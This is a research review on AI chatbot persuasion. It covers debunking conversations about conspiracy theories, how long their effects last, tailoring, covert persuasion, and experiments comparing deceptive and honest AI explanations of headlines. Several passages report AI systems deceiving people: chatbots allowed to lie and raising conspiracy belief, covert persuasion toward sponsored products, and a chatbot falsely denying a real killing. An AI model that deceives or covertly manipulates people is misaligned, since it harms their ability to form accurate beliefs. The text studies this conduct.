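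*Just the facts*, a 2025 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, compared eight versions of the debunking conversation to find out what makes it work, and most versions worked. To explain why the change lasts, researchers would need the same kind of design, randomly assigning people to different versions and comparing them weeks later. Comparing the separate studies in the table can't replace that, because they differ in topic, country, chatbot, starting beliefs and the method for calculating how much of the change remained.

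What people hear afterwards may also affect how long the change lasts. Most people probably go months without hearing anyone argue that the Apollo landings were fake, while arguments about current politics are hard to avoid. Competing messages would then make a change in political opinion fade faster, however good the original conversation was. This is only a guess, but it would also fit how quickly the effects of fact-checks fade during an election campaign.

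### How long does an AI-induced false belief last?

Every follow-up so far has measured a change that the researchers had no strong reason to undo. After the 2024 conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants about the limitations of AI models, but they didn't need to restore anyone's belief in a conspiracy theory. If an experiment persuades someone of something false, researchers can't ethically leave the belief uncorrected for two months to see whether it lasts, so they normally correct it at the end of the session.

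Correcting deceived participants makes it hard to study how long their false beliefs last. If researchers recontacted them a month later, the results would show how much of the false belief had survived the correction. How long it would have lasted without one remains largely unmeasured. Danry and colleagues' comparison of honest and deceptive explanations, for example, relies on ratings that people revised within the same session.

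In the 2026 bunking experiments, Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the rise in conspiracy belief. This suggests that beliefs a chatbot has just created are not especially hard to correct. But outside an experiment, people misled by a chatbot may never get a correction, or may get one long after repeating the claim to others.

The correction itself might also wear off. In the fact-check results, half of the benefit was gone after a week. People who had read the correction might have drifted back towards the false claim, or people who hadn't might have forgotten the claim and become more accurate on their own. The gap between the two groups would shrink either way, and the gap in the antisemitism study shrank mostly because the control group changed. If corrected people do drift back, some participants in deception experiments could partly believe the false claim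 again weeks after leaving.

Of the experiments here, the political one comes closest to measuring persuasion that wasn't tied to the truth and wasn't corrected afterward. Its chatbots argued for whatever position they had been assigned, and some of their claims were inaccurate. After a month, 36–42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. But a political opinion isn't a false belief, and that figure covers all of GPT-4o's conversations together, so it doesn't show whether opinions based on false claims fade faster than those based on true ones.

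Beliefs changed by deception could fade faster than those changed by truthful conversation, because a person who looks up a false claim may find that it's wrong. But they could also last, because few people look things up, and someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that officials are hiding the truth has a reason to distrust what the officials say. Equal ratings at the end of a session are a fair comparison if both effects fade at the same rate, but they greatly overstate how well deception works if its effects vanish within days while truthful ones last for months.

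## What in the conversation changes people's minds?

The 2024 conversations differed from an ordinary fact-check in several ways, any of which could explain why they worked. The chatbot had plenty of evidence, but it was also polite, wrote at length and answered objections, and the researchers had told people that it was neutral. Part of the drop in belief might also come from the measurement. People rated a summary that often included their own evidence, so someone could lower the rating after giving up one bad argument and still believe the theory.

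In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. They released the work in 2025 and in November 2026 posted a revision that changes some of the numbers and adds a second experiment.

### Eight versions of the same conversation

The first experiment had 1,290 participants (1,297 in the 2025 version), all Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Of these, 333 had the original three-round conversation with GPT-4. Each of the seven variations had between 127 and 164 participants.

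| Version | What the researchers changed | Drop in belief, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Inform only | The AI had to give accurate information, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Short | The AI had to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Open about its aim | Participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
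| Debate | Participants learned that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Plain summary | The statement that people rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Early rating | People rated their belief before explaining the evidence for it | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No evidence | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

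Only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the original, by about 7 points. The 2025 abstract called this version's result a "null effect", but the revised drop of 3.8 points is significantly different from zero. This experiment had no control group, though. In the second experiment, the ratings of people who talked about something unrelated fell by 1.4 points, so the evidence-free conversation may have lowered ratings by only 2 or 3 points.

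The drop in belief doesn't seem to come from how the researchers measured it, since belief fell by about as much when they changed the statement people rated or moved the first rating earlier.

There is good evidence that none of these features is essential, but any one of them could still account for 2 or 3 points of the effect. For each of the six versions with similar results, the researchers estimated a probability of 97% or higher that it kept at least half of the original effect. But with groups of this size, they could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of that effect.

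### Arguing without evidence

The instructions for the evidence-free version banned rational argument, counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations, but GPT-4 still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. It used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

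As the researchers acknowledge, this version therefore removed several things at once, including facts, citations and reasoning. Its ban on alternative explanations would have ruled out most of what the chatbot wrote in the 2024 conversation about the Miami alien. So the experiment shows that people need some kind of argument to change their minds, but not how much the facts and the reasoning each contribute.

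The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, score the chatbot's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasive tactics, which they grouped into five families. Belief fell further when the message scored higher on factual rebuttal (4.9 points per standard deviation) or on citing sources and experts (3.2 points). Scores for rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had almost no relationship with belief change.

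These correlations could be misleading. Some theories have much stronger evidence against them than others, and a chatbot arguing against a weaker theory would probably both cite more evidence and persuade more people. The experiments provide better evidence that warmth isn't needed. In the short and inform-only versions, the chatbot scored more than a standard deviation lower on rapport than in the original, but neither version was detectably less effective.

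The researchers also asked people to explain their reactions. Those whose belief had weakened mostly credited tailored facts, evidence and logic. Those whose belief hadn't changed complained of too little depth or evidence, and some thought the AI was biased or untrustworthy. People aren't always good at knowing what changed their minds, and it is more flattering to credit the facts than the AI's niceness, but their explanations agree with the experiment.

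In the second experiment, the conversation was not detectably less effective for people who had already heard many counterarguments. A smaller effect on them would be expected if it worked by telling people things they had never heard. But people who thought the counterarguments they had heard were weak changed their beliefs less. The researchers suggest that finding the right evidence may matter more than supplying a lot of it. However, self-reports are a fairly crude measure of what people have heard before, and nobody checked whether the chatbot's arguments were new to participants.

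### One message or several

The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 903 participants. One group had the full conversation, another read a single message from the AI responding to their reasons, and a control group talked about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group.

After subtracting the control group's change, the researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth may add something, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in political experiments, where a static message had about two thirds to 70% of a conversation's effect, depending on the model.

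In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a proposition again after every message from the AI, GPT-5. These ratings can show when in the conversation people change their minds, which ratings taken only before and after can't. Most of the propositions were matters of opinion, such as whether social media make people stupid.

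A clustering algorithm sorted 84 people's ratings into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely moved, while the other 40 moved about eleven times as far on average, with a large early shift, a partial drift back, and then little change. The early shift fits well with the result that one message produces most of the change. The split between the groups also suggests that an average drop of 10 or 15 points can come from a mixture of people who change their minds a lot and people who don't change them at all.

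The two groups may not be two distinct kinds of people, since this type of algorithm returns however many groups the researcher asks for. Being asked for a rating every minute or so might also make people more aware of changing their minds. Nobody knows whether beliefs in conspiracy theories follow the same path as opinions about social media.

Moore and colleagues also found slightly less persuasion when messages relied more on authority, which seems to contradict the finding in *Just the facts* that citing sources helps. The result comes from only 32 people and is barely significant, though a larger existing dataset of debates showed a similar pattern. The two teams may also have meant different things by authority. One of Moore and colleagues' examples is a message mentioning what an emergency-room doctor had told the speaker, which is very different from citing an engineering report.

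The amount of information seems to matter more in some settings than in others. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and traced its advantage to supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. But in *Just the facts*, the short version used half as many words with no apparent loss of effect.

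These results may not conflict. Even the short conversations contained about 18 factual claims, compared with 26 in the original ones. Few people could come up with 18 relevant claims about the Kennedy assassination in under ten minutes without preparation. More evidence may add little beyond a certain point, and the short conversations may already have passed it.

### Fitting the argument to the person

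*Just the facts* doesn't test Costello and colleagues' original explanation, tailoring, because every version with evidence was tailored, including the single message.

In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues compared two kinds of tailoring in two experiments before the 2024 US presidential election. The participants were about 1,800 Republicans who believed that there had been fraud in the 2020 election. In one version, the chatbot argued against the claims that the person had made. In another, it did the same, but with a summary of the person's values and instructions to fit its arguments to them without making this obvious. In a third, it told people that the claim was false without giving reasons.

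In the first experiment, the claims version lowered people's confidence in their own fraud claim by 4.1 points more than the bare statement did, and the version with values lowered it by 2.2 points more. On the broader question of whether fraud had changed the election result, the corresponding figures were 3.7 and 2.4 points. The differences between the two tailored versions were well within what chance could produce.

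The two kinds of tailoring didn't differ significantly, as the abstract correctly states, but this result is easy to misread. The prompt with values contained everything in the claims prompt, so the experiment tested whether values add anything to a tailored rebuttal, and they apparently don't. The experiment didn't test arguments from values alone. After the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons, only the claims version reliably beat the bare statement.

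The second experiment dropped the values version and added a control group that debated cats and dogs. Compared with that group, the claims version lowered people's confidence in their own claim by 4.4 points, and the bare statement had no effect. This agrees with the evidence-free result in *Just the facts*, though the comparison is imperfect because the bare statements came from GPT-4o and the tailored arguments from GPT-4 Turbo.

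These effects are about a third as large as those in the other debunking experiments. Some of the gap is probably because election fraud was a live partisan issue at the time and 87% of the participants had voted for Trump in 2020. That may not explain all of it, because the 2024 conversations had worked much better on claims about the same election. The 2024 participants had named the theory themselves, whereas Hopkins and colleagues asked everyone about the election.

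None of these experiments compared a tailored rebuttal with a good generic one on the same conspiracy theory, so the case for tailoring still depends more on the variety of believers' reasons than on a direct test.

### Who people think is talking

After the 2024 paper, the psychologist Annie Duke suggested in the *Washington Post* that the chatbot worked because it wasn't a person, and that believers might be less inclined to defend their identity when arguing with a machine. According to Nautilus, Costello had often heard versions of this idea, and the team tested it by telling some participants that the AI would try to persuade them (the "open about its aim" version in the table) or that the conversation was a debate (the "debate" version).

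Neither framing did detectable harm, but they were weaker tests than they sound. Both groups read the same introduction as everyone else with one sentence added, so they were still asked to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". Someone who had learned that the AI aimed to change their mind could still have thought of it as a fair opponent.

Boissin and colleagues changed the apparent speaker more directly. All 955 participants talked with GPT-4o for two rounds, but the researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, a word chosen to suggest a human. They also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a human-like tone. Neither change made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5.

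Not everyone believed the label. In the expert group, 45% later showed in writing that they thought the speaker was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Many people also quit partway through, 47.5% in the expert group and 42.7% in the AI group, but the label still made no difference when the researchers assumed that everyone who quit had kept their belief. The word "expert" could also have hidden an effect, if people resist humans but trust experts and the two reactions cancelled out.

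Ballot and colleagues got a different result with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. They told participants in the human-label group that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, rather than an expert. Belief fell by about 13 points with the human label and 7 with the AI label, and participants thought the "human" was more neutral. The team suggests that people are warier of AI on health, where more is at stake, and that distrust of chatbots may have grown since the earlier study.

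Their comparison has a weakness because they excluded 87 people, probably around a third of those given the human label, who doubted that they were talking to a human. The excluded people had similar starting beliefs to the rest, but people who suspect a trick may also be less open to the argument. If so, excluding them would make the human label look more effective than it was.

A third team (Tomaino 2026, *From People to Prompts*) found that people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. The experiments covered matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Ballot and colleagues had expected something similar but found no clear difference in how much people argued back.

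The AI label made no difference, cut the effect by nearly half, or increased it, depending on the study. The topics vary so much that it is hard to say which result is typical. In both debunking studies, the AI's arguments worked under either label, which is difficult to explain if people were simply deferring to a machine.

People's opinions of AI have some influence on how much they change their minds. Pooling three experiments with 2,594 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received a strong warning about the AI's political bias were less likely to say it had been persuasive (d = −0.31).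 An AI with a reputation for taking sides might be much less persuasive than the supposedly neutral one in most of these experiments.

### Hiding the purpose

An AI can also deceive people about its aims while telling them only true things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this outside a survey in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 people who had access to a chatbot for eight weeks.

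The researchers gave one group a chatbot altered to argue against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

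The 21 to 1 difference can't be attributed to openness alone, because the two groups differed in how much argument they got and how concentrated it was, as well as in whether they knew what the AI was doing. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and most people presumably don't talk to a chatbot about economic policy very often, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. People's last covert argument might also have been days or weeks old when they gave their opinion.

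The researchers conclude that experiments assigning people to a persuasive conversation probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into one. That seems right for this kind of covert influence, at least on a topic people seldom raise.

Hidden influence can be much stronger when the person has already come to talk about the relevant subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, they chose sponsored books nearly three times as often. Choosing a free book isn't the same as changing a belief, and people probably give it less thought, but the experiment makes it hard to argue that covert persuasion is generally weak.

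*Just the facts* tests the effect of hiding the AI's purpose more cleanly than either of these, although the researchers designed the test to answer a different question. In the original version, participants read that the conversation was meant to show how humans and AI engage around complicated topics, while the AI was told to persuade them "very effectively". In the open version, the AI had the same instructions, but participants knew the aim. The open version's effect was 1.8 points smaller, with an interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger, so hiding the aim added little if anything.

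The best-known examples of truthful persuasion involved some concealment, because people didn't know the AI's job was to change their minds. Telling people this made little difference, so the concealment probably isn't why the conversations worked.

All of this concerns deception about purpose. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued about a policy, and policy questions often have no correct answer. The design also did not require it to make false claims. Its small effect is therefore no reason to think that lying about facts is ineffective.

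### Evidence, or things that look like evidence

The case that evidence causes most of the change in people's beliefs is fairly strong, but "evidence" in these experiments means statements that the AI presents as evidence. The researchers had a model sort the AI's claims by type, not by accuracy, so an invented measurement would have counted as a specific factual claim, just like a real one.

One of the paper's examples is a claim that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the steel in a burning building reached up to 1,000°C. If this refers to the twin towers, it is slightly wrong, because the institute estimated that the air inside them reached about 1,000°C and that the steel was cooler. A participant could not easily have noticed the error, and the claim sounds authoritative either way.

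Errors like this were probably rare, as in the 2024 conversations. But like the 2024 experiments, *Just the facts* had no version in which the AI argued from false evidence. In the political experiments described in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the arguments with the most facts were the most persuasive but also tended to be less accurate. When Costello and colleagues allowed chatbots to lie in 2026, the chatbots could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

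## Does it work for other beliefs and outside the survey?

Many of the theories people chose in 2024 were decades old, so GPT-4 Turbo's training data contained plenty of rebuttals. Later experiments tried the same method on beliefs that looked harder to change because they were tied to prejudice or political identity, or concerned events that had happened only days before.

### Antisemitic theories

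In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues asked about 2,400 Americans to rate six antisemitic claims, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events for their own benefit. About half rated at least one claim above 50, and these 1,224 people made up the sample. They explained the claim they had rated highest in their own words, and some then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The researchers instructed the model to be ambitious and to stick mostly to facts instead of scolding people.

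One of the two comparison groups talked with Claude about working from home. The other did the same and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message gave no counterarguments.

The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the first group and by 9.3 compared with the second. These effects are close to the 2024 results for ordinary conspiracy theories, so the link to prejudice didn't make these beliefs much harder to change on average. The conversation lowered belief less among the quarter of people who believed most in the antisemitic theories, and among those who viewed Jews least favorably.

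David Rand described one of these conversations in an interview with The Wall Street Journal. The participant thought that Jews control the media, and the chatbot listed major media companies that Jews don't own. When the participant said that Jews at least run Meta, the chatbot replied that institutional investors and a board control the company, not Mark Zuckerberg alone. The participant's rating went from 89 to 20.

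The reply about Meta is misleading, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes. The list of companies was fair evidence against the participant's claim, which is false whoever runs Meta. But the AI used a dubious statement to support a true conclusion, and the participant had no easy way to notice.

Rabb and colleagues also tested whether correcting the belief would improve people's feelings toward Jews, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the whole sample it didn't, with a difference of less than 1 point from the control group. Among the 266 people who had started below 50, favorability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group. The researchers had planned in advance to check whether the effect depended on people's starting views, so this result is more credible than one found by searching the data for subgroups. Still, 266 people split three ways is a small sample,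 and someone who moves from 30 to 37 still has an unfavorable view.

### Events still in the news

A chatbot that persuades with evidence should have trouble changing beliefs when there isn't any evidence yet. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Within a week, half of Americans in a representative survey had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it.

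For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) began one experiment three days after that shooting and ran a second in September 2025, about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The results cover people whose written answers sounded at least possibly conspiratorial, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

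The chatbots were versions of Google's Gemini whose training had ended before the events, so the researchers gave them instructions containing the known facts, the rumors that investigators had ruled out, and the still-open questions. Some participants debated cats and dogs with the chatbot instead, and others read a list of 15 fact-checked pieces of information about the event.

| Belief | People | Drop compared with an unrelated chat | Drop compared with a short alternative |
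|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | 13.1 points | 9.3 points (a warning) |
| The attempt on Trump | 472 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points (a list of facts) |
| The killing of Kirk | 1,042 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points (a list of facts) |

The effect for new events was about half as large as for old theories. Lack of evidence may explain some of this, but the participants were also less convinced to begin with. They started at an average of about 64 on the questions about a conspiracy, while the 2024 participants started above 80.

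After the assassination attempt on Trump, when less information was available, the chatbot relied less on facts and reasoning than in conversations about classic theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. After Kirk's death, when officials had released more information, its arguments were much like its usual ones. The effects on belief were almost the same size for both events. This suggests that careful reasoning about missing evidence can partly substitute for evidence, but no experiment has randomly varied these strategies for new events.

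The list of facts lowered belief by only about a point more than the chat about cats and dogs. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing a tailored argument with generic information, since the list and the chatbot's instructions contained much of the same information. But a list of facts isn't a rebuttal, and a conversation probably holds people's attention better.

New events are especially risky for chatbots. In 34 conversations in the second experiment, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, even though the researchers had given it the facts and let it search the web. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, and leaving them out didn't change the immediate results. Outside an experiment, a debunking chatbot that denies a real killing could easily strengthen someone's suspicion of a cover-up.

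The conversations also didn't increase trust in the official account of the assassination attempt on Trump, perhaps because there was barely any official account. Trust in the official account of Kirk's death rose by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated chat, but not significantly more than among people who read the list.

In both cases, the researchers later tested whether the conversation had made people less ready to believe the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the first shooting, a second gunman was found hiding on Trump's property. Among the 270 believers who answered a new survey, the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden were about half as high in the debunking group. The second follow-up, which was larger and preregistered, found no effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church (a difference of 0.5 points, interval from 3.3 lower to 2.4 higher). General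 conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had come back. The evidence for protection against future theories is therefore weak.

### Climate doubts

Many people who have doubts about climate change don't deny it. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), but 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem and 8% worried about the economic effects of climate policies, neither of which a chatbot can simply correct.

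Unlike a standard message about the scientific consensus, the conversation made people less sure of their reservations. It also did more than the message to make people willing to accept sacrifices for the climate. The effect was smaller among Republicans than among Democrats and independents, and about 35% to 40% of it remained after a month.

University of Queensland researchers found that talking to ChatGPT had small, inconsistent effects on climate scepticism that tended to shrink over time, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reports that the effects had disappeared completely after two weeks. In that paper's own experiment, a chatbot did no better than a web search at helping people understand which personal actions help the climate. Climate doubts seem to respond less reliably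 than conspiracy theories, and Hopkins and colleagues found the same for claims of fraud in the 2020 election.

### Are people just being obliging?

Rabb and colleagues included the warning message partly to test for demand effects. The message makes the researchers' view of the belief obvious, so participants who wanted to please them should have lowered their ratings after reading it.

They did, but only by about 4 points, compared with 13 after the conversation. Rabb and colleagues conclude that their results "cannot be dismissed as demand effects". The 4 points might not reflect politeness, because some people may have taken the AI's verdict seriously. But several minutes with an AI that patiently answers every objection probably creates more pressure to concede than one message does, so politeness could account for more than 4 points of the change after the conversation.

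Other results also count against politeness as the main explanation. In *Just the facts*, announcing the AI's aim didn't increase the effect, and the chatbot that gave no evidence had little effect although its aim was just as obvious. After the attempt on Trump's life, people rated their own theory lower but didn't report more trust in the official account. Participants trying to please would presumably have done both.

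Costello and colleagues add that a month or two later, people are unlikely to remember what a researcher wanted. This is a good argument that the lasting part of the effect isn't politeness, but some of the part that fades could have been.

### Who takes part

The conspiracy experiments described so far mostly recruited Americans who take online surveys for pay, and kept those willing to write about their beliefs. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, more than 8,000 people began the survey and 955 were in the final sample, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. Many of the others presumably held no suitable belief, but such screening also excludes people who don't want to explain their beliefs to a stranger.

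In the experiment after the assassination attempt on Trump, 32 people quit during the debunking conversation, compared with 3 in the chat about cats and dogs and none in the group with the list. The researchers counted the people who quit as unchanged. Under a harsher assumption about who had left, the conversation still reduced belief in people's own theories more than the unrelated chat did, but its advantage over the list was no longer certain. Neither analysis can account for people who would never have signed up.

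The effect is fairly general within the samples. Political party made no reliable difference in the experiments on antisemitic theories and on the two shootings. After Kirk's death, people who believed their theory more strongly changed their beliefs slightly more than others, the opposite of what Rabb and colleagues found for the most antisemitic quarter of participants. The newer experiments didn't recruit radicalised groups either, so Toribio-Flórez's doubts about using the method on them, raised with Science Media Centre Spain, still stand.

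### What people do afterwards

People may lower their belief ratings without acting differently, and the 2024 experiments measured only intentions. The Kirk experiment measured support for political violence, which was already about 12 out of 100 in the control group and no lower after debunking. Costello and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour in their bunking experiments. Debunking improved the mock social media posts that people wrote, but nobody published them.

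The best evidence on real behaviour comes from a vaccine trial in China. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, studied 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. HPV is the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and parents in these areas had to pay for the vaccine themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 90 school classes to get a chatbot for two weeks and 90 to get the usual local vaccine promotion. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew on an expert-checked database of information from health authorities.

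After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the other parents. Most of these were self-reported bookings. Vaccination records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other group. The preferred vaccine was in short supply, so parents had little time to get their daughters vaccinated. In the chatbot group, 49.1% of parents had also consulted a health professional, compared with 17.6% in the other group.

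The attitudes of parents who used the chatbot barely differed from the other group's. Willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and confidence in the vaccine rose by similar amounts. But the chatbot group's scores on a 10-point HPV knowledge test rose by 0.7 points more, and they also improved more on the questions that asked parents to spot false rumors.

This is the reverse of the conspiracy experiments, which found changes in belief but didn't measure what people did. Nearly three quarters of the parents were willing from the start, so the chatbot probably did more to help willing parents act than to persuade doubters. The researchers also sent the chatbot group a link every four days, and the reminders alone may have prompted some bookings. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot built on accurate information can change real decisions, but much weaker evidence that someone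 who gives up a false belief will behave differently.

### Who would open the chat?

Rabb and colleagues say a central challenge is that even an effective conversation can't help people who never have it. They also worry that believers might see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy. They suggest being open about the chatbot's goals and instructions.

In the vaccine trial, about 81% of parents used the chatbot, typically logging in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. These were good conditions for take-up, since teachers had recruited the parents and the researchers kept sending reminders. A person who is sure that the government is lying has less reason to start using the chatbot than a parent wondering about side effects.

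People who doubt climate change are reluctant to read about it. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon had an AI reword headlines so that sceptics would expect to disagree less and feel less annoyed, while keeping the facts. Sceptics engaged more with the new headlines. Getting someone to click is easier than getting them to debate a chatbot, but the result suggests that how sceptics are invited to engage matters as well as the argument they then read.

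Sceptics may also not return to the chatbot. *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes an earlier experiment in which people who doubted human-caused climate change were disappointed with the conversation but ended it closer to the scientific consensus. An experiment that pays people to finish can change the minds of participants who dislike the chatbot, but outside an experiment they can stop at any time.

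Rand told The Wall Street Journal that in newer experiments, people were less interested in talking to a condescending expert, even though condescension didn't make the expert's arguments less effective. He suggested that someone with a friend who believes a conspiracy theory could open DebunkBot, the team's free public chatbot, and get the friend to talk to it on the spot. The team has also built versions that reply to posts on the social network Bluesky when someone tags them, and plans versions for X and Facebook. Everyone reading the thread can see these replies, including people who would never have opened a chat. But a public reply is closer to an ordinary fact-check than to the conversations in the experiments, and Rand gave no figures for how many people's minds the replies change.

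## What is the evidence that deceptive AI persuades more than honest AI?

Most of the conversations described so far pushed people towards accurate beliefs, so they can't show whether pushing people away from the truth works better. Two teams have tried both on similar people with similar material, using claims that have known answers. Danry and colleagues used short written explanations of news headlines, and a team of 40 researchers used live chats during a paid quiz.

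### Explanations of news headlines

Danry and colleagues prepared their explanations in advance, so everyone assigned the same kind of explanation for a headline read the same text. They showed GPT-3 a dozen sample explanations from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, then had it write ten explanations for each of 40 headlines, five with the right verdict and five with the wrong one. A program ranked the results, favoring explanations that stayed close to the headline's subject and repeated fewer words. The researchers checked the top-ranked ones for accuracy and logic, with guidance from a professional fact-checker, and discarded some at random to balance the set. This left 28 headlines (17 true and 11 false), each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds did not differ detectably in length, tone, reading difficulty or subjectivity.

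One of the true headlines reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The deceptive message labelled it false, said that "Biden has never visited troops in Poland", and added that he had visited troops in Germany who might be sent there. The honest message labelled it true and said only that "Biden was in Poland in March." Someone who didn't know the answer might well prefer the deceptive message, because only that message addresses the claim about the troops.

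The full set of explanations is more balanced than that pair, which makes honesty look weak. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (2024), lists every explanation and whether the researchers judged it logically valid, meaning that if the explanation is true, the verdict must be right. They judged 14 of the 28 deceptive explanations valid, and 14 of the honest ones.

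Some "honest" explanations in the list also contain errors. In one, Barack Obama has only two Supreme Court nominations, which leaves out Elena Kagan's, and in another, NATO's secretary-general has the title of deputy. The trivia item about the black box is labeled correctly in the list, so the reversed label in the same paper's illustration was probably an error only in the illustration.

Of the 589 participants, 289 saw only verdicts and 300 also saw explanations. About half of the messages each person saw were wrong. The slider for the second rating started at the person's first rating, so anyone who was unconvinced could leave it there.

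### How far the explanations moved people

On true headlines, honest explanations changed people's ratings by an average of 0.54 points on the five-point scale, and deceptive ones changed them by 0.94, a difference of 0.40. On false headlines, the averages were 0.39 and 0.68, a difference of 0.29. The deceptive explanations therefore moved ratings about 1.7 times as far in both cases. (The table with these figures has the column headings "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", but the number of ratings in each column shows that they are false and true headlines.)

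These are absolute changes, so they don't show which way people moved, but the ratings people gave afterwards provide a check. Whether a headline came with an honest or a deceptive message was random, so both groups of readers should have started with about the same average rating. If everyone who moved went the way the message pushed, the gap between the two groups' final averages should equal the sum of their average changes. For true headlines, the sum is 1.48 and the gap is 1.41. For false headlines, the sum is 1.07 and the gap is 1.03. Nearly all of the movement was therefore in the direction the AI argued for.

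The same arithmetic implies that people started at about 3.25 for true headlines and 2 for false ones. Because they already leaned toward the correct answers, their ratings had more room to move when the AI argued for the wrong ones, which could explain at least part of the difference.

The regression coefficients in the paper can be added up to give the average final rating for each kind of message:

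| | Right verdict only | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict only | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |

After reading deceptive explanations, people rated the false headlines as slightly more believable than the true ones. When they saw a wrong verdict without an explanation, they still rated the true headlines as slightly more believable.

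Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict moved people about 0.25 points further from the truth, for both true and false headlines. The effects are larger according to the paper, with deceptive explanations raising belief in false headlines by 0.32 points more than the wrong verdict alone, and lowering belief in true ones by 0.72 points more. But those numbers are interaction terms, which compare one difference with another, so they overstate the effect of the explanation itself. The 0.32 is the effect of adding an explanation to a wrong verdict on a false headline (up 0.25) minus the effect of adding one to a right verdict (down 0.07). The same calculation for true headlines gives −0.40, and the −0.72 is −0.40 minus 0.32.

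Explaining a correct verdict moved people only 0.15 points closer to the truth on true headlines and 0.07 on false ones, so explanations helped deception more than honesty. But most of the effect came from the verdict itself, since the gap between ratings after correct and wrong verdicts was about 70% as large without explanations as with them. People deferred a good deal to a bare "true" or "false" from an AI, although about half of the verdicts they saw were wrong.

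### Logic, knowledge and trust

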